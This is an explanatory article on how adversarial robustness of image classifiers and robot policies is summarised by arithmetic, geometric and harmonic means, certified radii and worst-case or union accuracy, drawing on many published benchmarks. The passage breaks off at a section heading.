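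Robustness scores have no fixed total, so only the first half of the method carries over. If an evaluator runs 200 trials under each condition, the smallest positive score is 0.005, and 65% of that is 0.00325. With three conditions, a zero would then multiply the geometric mean by 0.15. This gives a reason for the choice of constant, but the constant now depends on the number of trials. With 2,000 trials it would be 0.000325, and a zero would multiply the mean by 0.07. The larger penalty makes some sense, because 2,000 failures in a row are stronger evidence of a true zero than 200 are, but results based on different numbers of trials are not comparable.

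## Clean accuracy and robust accuracy combined into one number

Many papers on image classifiers average a model's accuracy on unaltered inputs (its clean accuracy) and its accuracy under an attack (its robust accuracy) to show how well the model balances the two. An ordinary classifier has very high clean accuracy and robust accuracy at or near zero, so its average can be middling or close to zero, depending on the type of mean.

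### Why an undefended classifier fails under attack

Ordinary training adjusts a classifier to label unaltered images correctly, but does not discourage large reactions to tiny changes. An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate which way to change each pixel value to increase the model's error. A common rule limits each change to 8/255 of the value's range, which a person would hardly notice. But even a 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 such values, and the attacker changes all of them in the harmful direction, so the small effects add up.

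In *Mitigating Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off via Balanced Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation*, Zhao, Wang and Wei (2023) tested ResNet-18, a common classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten equally common classes. Without a defence, the model classified 94.57% of unaltered images correctly. The FGSM attack, which changes each image in a single step in the direction that increases the model's error, cut this to 18.60%. PGD, which takes many smaller steps and recalculates the direction after each one, cut it to 0%, as did AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

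The usual defence, adversarial training, trains the model on attacked images, which lowers its clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 defended models with undefended ones of the same or a similar design. The average loss in clean accuracy ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points across four benchmarks.

### The Harmonic Robustness Score

Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Robustness*, proposed the Harmonic Robustness Score (HRS), the harmonic mean of clean accuracy C and robust accuracy A:

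HRS = 2CA/(C + A).

They chose the harmonic mean because it reflects extreme differences better than the arithmetic mean does, so a very low score on either side shows up in the result. For users who care more about one side, they added a weighted version:

HRS_β = (β² + 1)·CA/(β²C + A).

This is a weighted harmonic mean in which robust accuracy has a weight of β²/(1 + β²), so β = 2 gives it 80%. If A is 0, HRS_β is still 0 for every positive β.

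When A is very small, HRS is almost exactly twice the robust accuracy and clean accuracy hardly matters.

Devaguptapu and colleagues scored ten undefended networks on CIFAR-10 under a ten-step PGD attack. DenseNet-169 had the highest HRS, 41.06, with 94.74% clean accuracy and 26.21% robust accuracy. Proxyless-NAS had the best clean accuracy, 97.92%, but its robust accuracy was only 3.22% and its HRS was the lowest, 6.23. The arithmetic mean also ranks DenseNet-169 first and Proxyless-NAS last, but their scores are much closer, at 60.5 and 50.6. Only ResNet-18 ranks higher under HRS than under the arithmetic mean, moving from fourth to second.

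Their undefended ResNet-18 got 24.27% of images right under attack, while the one that Zhao and colleagues tested with 20 steps of PGD got none right, although both attacks had the same cap on pixel changes. The HRS is 38.5 in the first case and 0 in the second, while the arithmetic mean falls only from 58.9 to 47.3. A weak attack can therefore produce a nonzero robust accuracy for a model that would score zero under a stronger one, and this changes the harmonic mean much more than the arithmetic mean.

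### Certified radius and the ART score

Accuracy under an attack shows only that this particular attack failed. A certified radius is the largest change to a given image for which a mathematical procedure can prove that the classifier still gives the right answer. The size of a change is measured here as the most that any pixel's value changes. If the classifier is already wrong on the unaltered image, the radius is zero.

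In *Adaptive Certified Training*, Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2023) calculate the radius by starting with the range of values each pixel could take under a change of a given size. They then work out, layer by layer, the range of possible final scores for each class. If the lowest possible score for the right class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no change of that size can cause an error. A search finds the largest size, up to a chosen cap, for which this guarantee holds, and that size is the radius. They average the radii over the test set and divide by the cap, which gives an average certified radius (ACR) between 0 and 1.

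Their Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff (ART) score is a geometric mean:

ART = √(accuracy × ACR).

They chose it because the scale of a radius is arbitrary. Multiplying every radius by a constant c multiplies every ART score by √c, which leaves the ranking unchanged. With the harmonic mean, the same rescaling can change the ranking. Suppose one model has accuracy 0.9 and ACR 0.36, and another has accuracy 0.5 and ACR 0.48. The first has the higher harmonic mean, 0.514 to 0.490. If the evaluator halves both radii by changing the divisor, the second has the higher harmonic mean, 0.324 to 0.300. The first model has the higher ART score in both cases.

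The argument applies to a change of divisor but not to a change of cap. Raising the cap can increase the radii that had reached the old limit while the others stay the same, and this may change the ranking.

ART also gives accuracy more weight than the formula suggests. As *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) points out, misclassified images count as zero in the average radius, so ACR already includes accuracy. Write r for the average radius, as a share of the cap, over only the images that the model classifies correctly. Then ACR is accuracy × r, and

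ART = accuracy × √r.

A 1% relative rise in accuracy raises ART by 1%, while the same rise in r raises it by about 0.5%.

A zero ACR is also weaker evidence than a zero under attack. It means the procedure could prove nothing, possibly because its ranges were too loose. ART still gives such a model a score of zero, just as HRS does for a model that an attacker has actually defeated.

### Ten training methods under two means

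Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*, rank training methods by the harmonic mean of clean and robust accuracy, which they favour because it penalises models that give up robustness to raise their clean accuracy. In their Joint Distillation (JD), a smaller "student" network learns to imitate two larger "teachers", one trained on unaltered images and the other on attacked ones.

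They compared ten methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 under four attacks. JD had the highest harmonic mean in seven of the eight comparisons, but recalculating the results with the arithmetic mean puts B-MTARD, the two-teacher method of Zhao and colleagues, first in seven of the eight.

| Dataset and attack | Arithmetic: B-MTARD | Arithmetic: JD | Harmonic: B-MTARD | Harmonic: JD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
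| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 74.9 | 72.4 | 72.1 | 70.6 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 70.2 | 69.4 | 64.9 | 66.3 |
| CIFAR-10, CW | 69.4 | 68.8 | 63.6 | 65.4 |
| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | 67.3 | 68.0 | 60.0 | 64.2 |
| CIFAR-100, FGSM | 49.7 | 48.0 | 44.8 | 45.3 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 47.1 | 46.6 | 40.1 | 43.1 |
| CIFAR-100, CW | 45.6 | 45.4 | 37.2 | 41.0 |
| CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | 44.2 | 44.1 | 34.1 | 38.8 |

(CW is the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small change that causes an error.)

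B-MTARD, in the last row, is the most extreme case. It ranks first of the ten by arithmetic mean, though only by 0.04 points, and last by harmonic mean. It has 65.25% clean and 23.06% robust accuracy, against 59.45% and 28.79% for JD, so its clean accuracy is 5.80 points higher and its robust accuracy 5.73 points lower. These differences nearly cancel in the arithmetic mean. In the harmonic mean, by the sensitivity formulas, a point of robust accuracy has about four times the weight of a point of clean accuracy at JD's scores. The two rankings disagree this much even though no score in the comparison is near zero.

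Zhao and colleagues had evaluated B-MTARD by the arithmetic mean and also used that mean to choose which saved version of each model to report. So each team's method does best on the mean it adopted. This doesn't show that either team picked its mean to win, but a reader who sees only one ranking would not learn how much the ranking depends on the choice of mean.

Other comparisons show smaller reversals. Gowda, Zonooz and Arani (2024), in *Conserve-Update-Revise to Cure Generalization and Robustness Trade-off in Adversarial Training*, use the HRS formula under the name Natural-Robustness Ratio. On a large network, their method, CURE, ranks first when the robust accuracy comes from the CW attack. With AutoAttack, it is still first by the sum of the two accuracies but third by their harmonic mean. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, report both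 means. In one of their CIFAR-10 tables, the older method KD+SWA leads by arithmetic mean, 66.94 to 66.82, while their own method leads by harmonic mean, 63.07 to 62.56.

### A classifier that always gives the same answer

A program that answers "cat" for every picture is right 10% of the time if there are ten equally common classes, and no attack can lower that, because the answer never changes. An undefended model, by comparison, might score 95% on unaltered images and 0% under attack.

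| Model | Clean | Robust | Arithmetic | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 95% | 0% | 47.5 | 0 |
| Always "cat" | 10% | 10% | 10 | 10 |

The useless program ranks above the undefended model by both harmonic and geometric mean, even though the undefended model works well when nobody attacks it. The undefended model would need a robust accuracy of about 5.3% to exceed the program's harmonic mean of 10.

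This also happens with published scores. On CIFAR-10, Proxyless-NAS has 97.92% clean accuracy but an HRS of 6.23, which ranks it below the program that always answers "cat". The problem shrinks as the number of classes grows, since a constant answer scores only 1 on CIFAR-100. It is worse with two equally common classes, where a constant answer scores 50 under every mean and beats even the undefended model's arithmetic mean of 47.5.

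Wang and Liu write that a low harmonic mean suggests a model may favour one kind of accuracy over the other. The constant classifier is a counterexample, because its two scores are equal but their harmonic mean is still low.

ART has the same weakness. A constant classifier gets 10% of images right, and each of those has the largest radius the cap allows, so its accuracy, ACR and ART are all 0.1. An accurate model with no certified images has an ART of 0. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) shows that, without a cap, the average radius can be misleading even before it is combined with accuracy. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image, takes a vote among the model's answers, and derives a certified radius from how lopsided the vote is. With two equally common classes and 50 copies per image, a constant classifier has an average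 radius of 0.565, while a classifier that is right on every image, with 90% of the votes, has 0.544. With 100 copies, the accurate classifier has the larger average radius, 0.756 to 0.750, but with 200 the constant classifier does, 0.913 to 0.909.

The arithmetic mean does not rank the constant answer first in the ten-class example, but it can rank an undefended model too high. If the undefended model has a robust accuracy of zero, a defended model gets a higher mean only if its robust accuracy is larger than the clean accuracy it lost. In tests by Zhao and colleagues on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of small photographs, an undefended network had a clean accuracy of 65.03% and scored 0% under AutoAttack, for a mean of 32.52. A network defended with Fair-ARD scored 46.64% and 17.51%, for a mean of 32.08, and so ranked lower.

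### Subtracting the chance level

Subtracting 10%, the accuracy of a constant answer, from every score does not correct the order of the arithmetic means, because it lowers each mean by exactly 10 points. The constant classifier then gets 0 and 0, for a mean of 0, and the undefended model gets 85 and −10, for a mean of 37.5. Evaluators often also divide by 90% to keep a perfect score at 100, but this changes no ranking either.

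The harmonic and geometric means stop working properly. A shift usually pushes a classifier towards chance, but an attacker pushes it below chance, so negative scores are routine. The geometric mean of 85 and −10 is the square root of a negative number. The harmonic formula still produces numbers, but they make no sense:

| Clean and robust accuracy | After subtracting 10 | Harmonic formula |
|---|---|---|
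| 95%, 0% | 85, −10 | −22.7 |
| 20%, 0% | 10, −10 | undefined |
| 15%, 0% | 5, −10 | +20 |
| 10%, 10% | 0, 0 | undefined |

A model that is barely better than guessing gets +20, while one that is right on 95% of unaltered images gets −22.7. The formula fails because its denominator, the sum of the two corrected scores, can pass through zero. The geometric mean also fails, because it is positive when both corrected scores are negative. A model at 5% and 0% has corrected scores of −5 and −10, so its geometric mean is about +7.

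Replacing negative scores with zero stops this, but the undefended model and the constant classifier then tie at zero. A small positive floor correctly ranks the undefended model higher. With a floor of one point, the undefended model's corrected scores become 85 and 1, with a harmonic mean of 1.98, against 1 for the constant classifier. Any floor below 85 gives the same order for these two models, but the size of the floor still affects comparisons with other models.

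The correction also moves the sensitive region from 0% to 10%. Two models with 90% clean accuracy and robust accuracies of 11% and 12% have ordinary harmonic means of 19.6 and 21.2. After the subtraction, the means become 2.0 and 3.9, so a one-point difference in robust accuracy nearly doubles the score.

Some scores can be negative and still make sense. *PushPull-Net* (Bennabhaktula, Alegre and colleagues, 2024) studies image corruptions such as noise and fog, and compares each model with a baseline. Its score is half the sum of the relative reduction in clean error and β times the relative reduction in corruption error, where β is a weight. A negative score means the model is worse than the baseline overall. Because the score is a weighted sum, a negative term lowers it.

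The weight β can still change the sign of the score. Suppose a model's clean error rises from 20% to 25%, a relative reduction of −0.25, while its corruption error falls from 60% to 54%, a relative reduction of 0.10. The score is −0.075 with β = 1 and +0.025 with β = 3. Bennabhaktula and colleagues consider β = 1 and, in one experiment, β = 2.81, the ratio of the baseline's two error rates.

### Choosing a model with one score or two

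A single number is most useful for choosing among many trained versions of a model. Training produces a series of saved versions, and varying settings such as the weight on attacked images produces more. A program that picks one automatically needs a rule for ranking them. For instance, Nurlanov and colleagues vary the weight on ordinary training and keep the version with the highest ART.

Versions of one model often have such similar scores that the choice of mean matters little. Takahashi and colleagues trained JD with 85%, 90% and 95% of the weight on attacked images. Under AutoAttack, the harmonic mean is highest at 90%, where it is 0.03 points above its value at 85%. The arithmetic mean is highest at 85%, where it is 0.08 points above its value at 90%. The choice of attack used to select a version may matter more. Wang and Liu select their saved versions by accuracy under PGD and use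 AutoAttack only for the final test, so that the selection cannot inflate their reported result.

Bunzel argues against comparing finished models by any single number, because it hides information, and instead plots clean accuracy against robust accuracy. The plot also marks the accuracy of undefended models, which shows how much the defence lowers accuracy. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the comparison has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is 5.9 points below that of the best undefended model.

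Plotting clean accuracy against robust accuracy is often enough to rank two models without averaging their scores. If one model is at least as good as another on both scores and better on one, no sensible average will rank it lower. In the CIFAR-10 results of Takahashi and colleagues under AutoAttack, JD beats six of its nine rivals this way. Comparing JD with the other three, including B-MTARD, requires a judgement about how much clean accuracy a point of robustness is worth.

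Someone who knows how often attacks will happen can make that judgement directly. If a share q of inputs are attacked, the model's overall accuracy is (1 − q)C + qA, which equals the equal-weight arithmetic mean when q is one half. On those CIFAR-10 figures, B-MTARD gets more inputs right than JD if q is below about 45%. The undefended ResNet-18 that Zhao and colleagues tested beats their B-MTARD version, which had 88.20% clean accuracy and 47.44% robust accuracy, if q is below about 12%. This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. If one successful attack could do serious damage, robust accuracy should get a weight greater than q.

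## Sixteen image classifiers against 180 attacks

Defences usually cover one or two ways of changing an image, but an attacker can choose from many. In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 classifiers against 180 attacks. On average across the attacks, the best model was about two-thirds as accurate as models trained on each specific attack, but every model failed almost completely under at least one attack.

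### Nine ways to change an image

The benchmark has nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths. Three change pixel values directly and differ in how they measure the size of the change. An ℓ∞ attack caps the largest change to any single value, an ℓ1 attack caps the sum of all the changes, and an ℓ2 attack caps the square root of the sum of their squares. Two more make similar changes to an image's compressed JPEG form. ReColor shifts colours, while StAdv and elastic attacks move pixels to bend the picture slightly. The last type caps a distance called LPIPS, which compares how another neural network responds to two images and is meant to match human perception.

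Many of the attacks are stronger than those the models were trained to resist. The ℓ∞ cap rises in steps of 0.005 to about 0.1 of the pixel range, roughly three times the common training cap of 8/255. Including unaltered images, there are 181 conditions, and the leading models were trained on at most 11.6% of them.

### Dividing by a specialist's accuracy

Attacks with the same nominal strength can differ greatly in difficulty. In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) tested undefended networks that classify handwritten digits. The networks' accuracy fell by 23.2 percentage points under one attack and by 5.5 under another of the same nominal strength. An accuracy of 30% can therefore be excellent under one condition and poor under another.

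Dai and colleagues correct for difficulty with a competitiveness ratio (CR). For each condition, they trained a ResNet-18 on that exact attack and used its accuracy, averaged over three training runs, as a reference. Then

CR = 100 × model's accuracy / reference accuracy.

A score of 100 means the model does as well as the specialist. Scores can exceed 100 because some tested models are larger than the reference. The average CR is the arithmetic mean of the ratios over all 181 conditions, and the worst-case CR is the lowest ratio.

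Dividing by the reference's accuracy gives hard attacks more weight. One extra percentage point of accuracy raises a model's ratio by 1.25 percentage points where the reference gets 80% of images right, and by 10 where it gets 10% right, so the same gain counts eight times as much in the average. Errors in the reference also have a larger effect on hard attacks. If a different training run had produced a reference of 11% instead of 10%, every model's ratio for that condition would be 9% lower. The ratio is undefined when the reference is zero.

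In theory the reference cannot be that low. Dai and colleagues define it as the best accuracy any model of the chosen kind could achieve, and a model that always answers "cat" gets 10% on CIFAR-10 under any attack. Dividing by the ideal reference therefore multiplies an accuracy by at most ten. But the trained ResNet-18 only approximates that ideal and may score below 10%.

An older metric, UAR, avoids the problem within each type of attack by summing accuracies over all strengths before dividing. Suppose the reference gets 80% against a weak version of an attack and 10% against a strong one, while a model gets 60% and 1%. The model's ratios are 75 and 10, so its average CR is 42.5. Its UAR is 61/90, or 67.8 on the same scale, because the strong version contributes little to either sum.

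### Two leaderboards with different leaders

Dai and colleagues ranked the models separately by average and by worst-case CR and published the top three of each ranking. Where a figure below is given as "at most", the model missed the top three in that ranking, so its score can't be higher than the third-place score.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Average CR | Worst-case CR |
|---|---|---|---|
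| MNG, with extra images | 88.87% | 67.76 | at most 2.47 |
| ℓ2 attacks, with synthetic images | 91.79% | 65.44 | at most 2.47 |
| MNG | 81.45% | 63.54 | at most 2.47 |
| Variation regularisation, LPIPS attacks | 72.47% | at most 63.54 | 3.30 |
| Perceptual adversarial training, LPIPS attacks | 71.58% | at most 63.54 | 3.04 |
| Manifold regularisation, no attacks | 72.14% | at most 63.54 | 2.47 |

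(MNG trains on a randomly chosen ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attack for each image and adds learned noise.)

The three models with the highest worst-case CR ranked fourth to sixth by average CR and had the lowest clean accuracies of the 16. Their worst-case scores are still very poor. A reference accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a CR of 3.30 means the model got at most 3.3% of images right under that condition. The program that always outputs "cat" would have a CR of at least 10 under every condition, so it would easily rank first by worst-case CR.

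The order of the three leading models depends on the division by reference accuracy. Dai and colleagues also tried dividing each model's lowest accuracy by the lowest reference accuracy. That divisor is the same for every model, so this version ranks models by their lowest accuracy alone. The same three models lead, but in reverse order.

To see how this can happen, suppose the reference gets 80% accuracy under one attack and 20% under another. Model A gets 2.4% and 1%, so its ratios are 3% and 5%. Model B gets 1.6% and 1.5%, so its ratios are 2% and 7.5%. Model A has the higher worst-case CR (3% to 2%), but model B has the higher worst-case accuracy (1.5% to 1%). Dai and colleagues preferred to compare each model with a specialist for each attack because they found the result easier to interpret. With that choice, variation regularisation, which some of them had proposed in 2022, also ranked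 first instead of third.

### The attacks behind the collapse

Attacks that move pixels were generally the hardest to resist. An elastic attack gives each pixel a small displacement, smooths the displacements so that neighbouring pixels move together, and adjusts them to increase the model's error. The best CR any model achieved, averaged over attack strengths, was 38.48 against elastic attacks and 50.35 against StAdv. None of the top three models by average CR achieved either score.

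Elastic attacks also explain why longer training raised the average CR but lowered the worst case. Dai and colleagues trained ResNet-18 models on LPIPS attacks for 200 epochs (passes through the training images) and tested versions saved along the way. When they broke down the worst-case CR by type of attack, it fell during training only for elastic attacks. Adding elastic attacks to the training changed this pattern little.

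The paper offers a simple explanation for why worst-case CR fell within the first 50 epochs for models trained on ℓ∞ attacks. An untrained network is essentially guessing, so it gets about 10% of images right even under the worst attack. As it learns to use the image's content, an attacker gains a way to mislead it. A falling worst-case score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that training destroyed any useful robustness.

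A million synthetic training images had a similarly uneven effect. They raised an LPIPS-trained model's average CR to 69.14 but hardly changed its worst-case CR, again because of elastic attacks. That average is higher than any on the leaderboard, but this experiment used weaker ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks.

### What other means would have shown

Dai and colleagues' paper gives summary scores, and the benchmark's website plots each model's accuracy against strength for every type of attack. Calculating the exact geometric and harmonic means would require the accuracies behind those graphs, but the summary scores are enough to bound them. The model with the highest average CR has a mean ratio of 67.76 and a lowest ratio of at most 2.47. The table is based on the assumption that some of this model's conditions have a very low ratio and all the others have equal ratios, which gives the highest geometric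 and harmonic means consistent with the average.

| Low ratios among the 181 | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at 2.47 | 67.8 | 66.9 | 59.4 |
| Ten at 2.47 | 67.8 | 59.4 | 28.1 |
| One at 0.01 | 67.8 | 64.9 | 1.8 |
| Ten at 0.01 | 67.8 | 43.9 | 0.2 |
| One at 0 | 67.8 | 0 | 0 |

A model would get a ratio of about 0.01 by classifying one of the 10,000 test images correctly under an attack where the reference is nearly perfect. With so many conditions, a single ratio that low reduces the geometric mean by only three points. An isolated near-failure would therefore have been almost as hard to see in the geometric mean as it is in the arithmetic mean, but easy to see in the harmonic mean.

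The leaders by worst-case CR have no zeros. If each of the top three models by average CR had a zero under some condition, all three would rank below the worst-case leaders under both the geometric and the harmonic mean. If their low ratios were few and small but not zero, the geometric mean could still rank the models as the average does. The summary scores do not show which is true.

### Averaging over attack strengths

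Each attack's 20 strengths give 20 points on a curve that shows how a model's accuracy falls as the cap on changes rises. Carlini and colleagues call this curve one of the most useful diagnostics.

The arithmetic mean of accuracy at evenly spaced attack strengths is approximately the average breaking strength, as a share of the highest strength tested. An image's breaking strength is the smallest strength at which the attack succeeds, and the image counts as correct at every strength below it. Images that survive the whole range count as breaking at the end of it. Carlini and colleagues similarly recommend the mean or median breaking distance as the best single number for attacks without a cap.

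The geometric mean has no such meaning here, and it depends heavily on the attack strength at which the evaluator stops. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at each of five ℓ∞ strengths and tested each model at all five. The last three columns below are recalculated from their accuracies, and strengths are in units of 1/255.

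| Training strength | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.09 | 57.86 | 8.94 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 32.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 93.09 | 86.80 | 76.80 | 51.01 | 20.50 | 65.6 | 57.9 | 48.2 |
| 2 | 91.11 | 85.81 | 79.28 | 61.39 | 28.68 | 69.3 | 64.2 | 57.9 |
| 4 | 88.51 | 83.92 | 78.61 | 65.51 | 36.57 | 70.6 | 67.5 | 63.7 |
| 8 | 84.07 | 80.27 | 75.82 | 65.71 | 43.10 | 69.8 | 68.0 | 65.8 |

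The model trained at strength 4 has the best arithmetic mean, but the one trained at strength 8 leads on the other two means because it does best against the strongest attack. If the tests had stopped at strength 2, the undefended model in the top row would have an arithmetic mean of 54.0 and a geometric mean of 36.6. Adding strengths 4 and 8 lowers these to 32.4 and 0. Every model's score reaches zero at some strength, so a wide enough range of tests would give all five models a geometric mean of zero.

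### Lowest accuracy and union accuracy

Suppose a test has 100 images. One attack defeats a model on the first 50 and another defeats it on the other 50. The model's accuracy is 50% under each attack, so its mean and lowest accuracy are both 50%. But an attacker who can use either attack on each image defeats the model on all 100, so its union accuracy is 0%. If both attacks defeated the model on the same 50 images, all three figures would be 50%.

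The difference lies in the order of the calculation. Write f(x, a) for 1 if the model is right on image x under attack a, and 0 if it is wrong. Then:

- lowest accuracy = the minimum over attacks of the average of f over images;
- union accuracy = the average over images of the minimum of f over attacks.

Union accuracy cannot exceed the lowest accuracy under any single attack. It cannot be lower than 100% minus the sum of the error rates under the separate attacks. In the two-attack example, that lower limit is 100% − 50% − 50% = 0%. No arithmetic, geometric or harmonic mean of the separate accuracies can show where union accuracy lies between these limits, because those accuracies do not include which images each attack defeats.

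Carlini and colleagues therefore want evaluators to take the worst result for each image before averaging. They consider this strictly more useful than reporting each attack separately, even though the strongest single attack often gives nearly the same figure. It also prevents unhelpful comparisons in which defence A does better against one attack and defence B against another, especially if one of the attacks is weak. The comparison is fair only if the attacker faces the same limits against both defences.

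Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, reported both accuracy under each attack type and union accuracy, the share of images a model gets right under every type. Their training method, multi steepest descent (MSD), builds attacks in steps, each using whichever of an ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1 change increases the model's error most. On CIFAR-10, the resulting model got 48.0% of images right under ℓ∞ attacks, 64.3% under ℓ2 and 53.0% under ℓ1. From these figures alone, its union accuracy could have been anywhere from 0% to 48.0%. It was 47.0%, so the model got only about ten of the 1,000 test images right under ℓ∞ attacks but wrong under another type.

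The overlap is sometimes smaller. One model trained on whichever of the three attacks increased its error most on each image. Its lowest accuracy was 39.4%, but its union accuracy was 34.9%. Another model, which trained on all three attacks for every image, had a mean accuracy of 53.8%, 1.3 points below MSD's 55.1%, but its union accuracy was 40.6%, 6.4 points below MSD's.

Maini and colleagues' results on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, include zeros and near-zeros. The means below are recalculated from their accuracies.

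| Trained against | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 90.3 | 13.6 | 4.2 | 36.0 | 17.3 | 9.3 | 3.7 |
| ℓ2 | 0.4 | 69.2 | 43.4 | 37.7 | 10.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| ℓ1 | 0.0 | 38.5 | 70.0 | 36.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| All three (MSD) | 62.7 | 67.9 | 65.0 | 65.2 | 65.2 | 65.1 | 58.4 |

Among the three models trained against a single type of attack, the ℓ∞ model is last by arithmetic mean and first by every other measure. Its geometric mean of 17.3 still greatly overstates its robustness, since an attacker who may use all three types defeats it on 96.3% of images. The MSD model's separate accuracies are similar, so all three of its means are about 65, but its union accuracy is 58.4%.

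Dai and colleagues object that the hardest attack can dominate union accuracy. If even the best possible model can only guess under one attack, no model's union accuracy can be better than guessing, however much it improves against other attacks. Worst-case CR partly corrects for this by dividing by the specialist's accuracy. That makes it a better measure of progress against attacks of unequal difficulty, but a poorer measure of security, because an attacker can pick the hardest attack. Worst-case CR also measures one condition at a time, so it leaves out the extra damage an attacker can do by choosing a different attack for each image.

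### Worst-case results from 2025 and 2026

Union accuracies against the three pixel-based attack types had left the near-zero range by 2020 and have risen steadily since. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) combines several specialised networks and selects among them for each input. Its union accuracy over ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks is 18.23% on CIFAR-100 and 39.65% on ImageNet-100, compared with 15.21% and 35.84% for MSD. Always predicting the same class would score about 1% on either dataset, since each has 100 classes.

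Mixing pixel changes with other kinds of attack is still much harder. In *TaFD*, Xie, He and Fang (2026) trained CIFAR-100 models on both ℓ∞ and colour attacks.

| Method | ℓ∞ attack | Colour attack | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAMP | 25.5% | 2.9% | 14.2% |
| MNG | 4.7% | 30.3% | 17.5% |
| TaFD | 13.6% | 37.4% | 25.5% |

RAMP does as well against the ℓ∞ attack as a model trained on that attack alone, but it fails almost completely against the colour attack. MNG, the method behind the 2023 leader by average CR, has the opposite weakness. TaFD, which sends each image to a part of the network suited to the suspected type of attack, raises the lower of the two accuracies to 13.6%, so its union accuracy over these two attacks can be no higher than that. Xie and colleagues use average accuracy under attack as their main measure.

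Some evaluations avoid near-zero scores by adjusting how strong the attacks are. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, used 21 attacks, including an elastic one. They adjusted the strengths of the attacks other than ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ until most left their starting CIFAR-10 model with between 20% and 60% accuracy. This keeps the attacks useful for comparing models, since an attack that defeats every model cannot distinguish between them. Further training with their method raised the weighted average from 33.51% to 51.79%. That average does not show whether any single attack still defeats the model, and the test no longer includes the strengths that would have produced zeros.

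Dai and colleagues' finding of near-total failure therefore still holds for broad sets of attacks. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness research, ranks worst-case performance under many attacks as the field's most important gap and names the 2023 benchmark as the closest attempt to address it. The review attributes the gap partly to the number of tests needed per model, which grows with the number of attacks multiplied by the number of strengths. It also notes that no known network design resists pixel changes, spatial distortions and changes such as colour shifts at once.

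## Seventeen robot policies under 22 kinds of shift

*LIBERO-Pro2.0*, an October 2026 benchmark, tests 17 robot policies, nine of which score 0.0% in one category. One of those nine, MolmoAct2, has the highest average of all 17. But its geometric mean is zero, which ranks it below a policy that does worse in all five other categories. This reversal is due partly to the choice of mean and partly to how the designers grouped the shifts. Luck may also contribute, since zero successes in a few hundred attempts does not prove that a policy never succeeds.

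### Eight tasks and six categories

The newer benchmark builds on LIBERO, a collection of 40 simulated tabletop tasks, such as putting cream cheese in a basket. Many policies now succeed on LIBERO more than 90% of the time. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), an earlier extension, removed the target object or replaced the instruction with meaningless text, and the policies still moved in almost the same way. It concluded that the high scores came from memorised movements. The newer benchmark's designers write that such behaviour does not by itself establish memorisation. In *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), milder changes reduced success rates from 95% to below 30%.

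Some of these changes reduce a policy's success rate almost to zero even though the task is possible. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite a success rate of 0.75% for the policy π0.5 on a new task in a familiar scene. A general reasoning model they trained by trial and error in simulation succeeds 57.4% of the time.

The newer benchmark keeps each task the same and changes the conditions. It tests every policy on eight tasks, two drawn at random from each of LIBERO's four suites of ten tasks. Of the 17 policies, 12 turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements, three also predict how the scene will develop, and two had extra training for robustness. The rankings below use the 22 shifts that are in place before a run starts and leave out the 20 that occur during it.

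| Category | Shifts | Examples | Share of published average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | 8 | Target moved, obstacle beside the path | 35.6% |
| Environment | 7 | Clutter, a different target object | 32.2% |
| Observation | 3 | Camera moved, image blurred | 13.8% |
| Execution | 1 | Timing of commands | 4.6% |
| Robot | 2 | Unusual starting pose, calibration error | 9.2% |
| Language | 1 | Reworded instruction | 4.6% |

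Testing 22 shifts on four suites would give each policy 88 scores, but the designers found one combination invalid and marked it as not applicable. The published average is the arithmetic mean of the other 87. If the designers had entered a zero instead, every policy's geometric mean over all 88 scores would be zero. *RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a framework for choosing among robot models, also distinguishes missing measurements from measured zeros by showing the missing ones as dashes.

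The zeros in the execution category all come from shift S20. Depending on the task, S20 adds a fixed delay, changes how often the controller sends commands or the policy replans, or changes how many planned actions the arm carries out before the policy gets a new observation. The change lasts for the whole run. It can matter because many policies plan several movements at once. For example, π0.5 plans ten and FastWAM plans 32.

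A score of 0.0% for "execution" makes MolmoAct2's weakness look broader than it is. Three of the shifts that occur during a run also disturb execution, by repeating commands, replaying an outdated plan or briefly taking control of the arm. MolmoAct2 succeeds 90.4% of the time under those shifts, and about 90% of the time when a delay is only temporary.

### How the ranking changes

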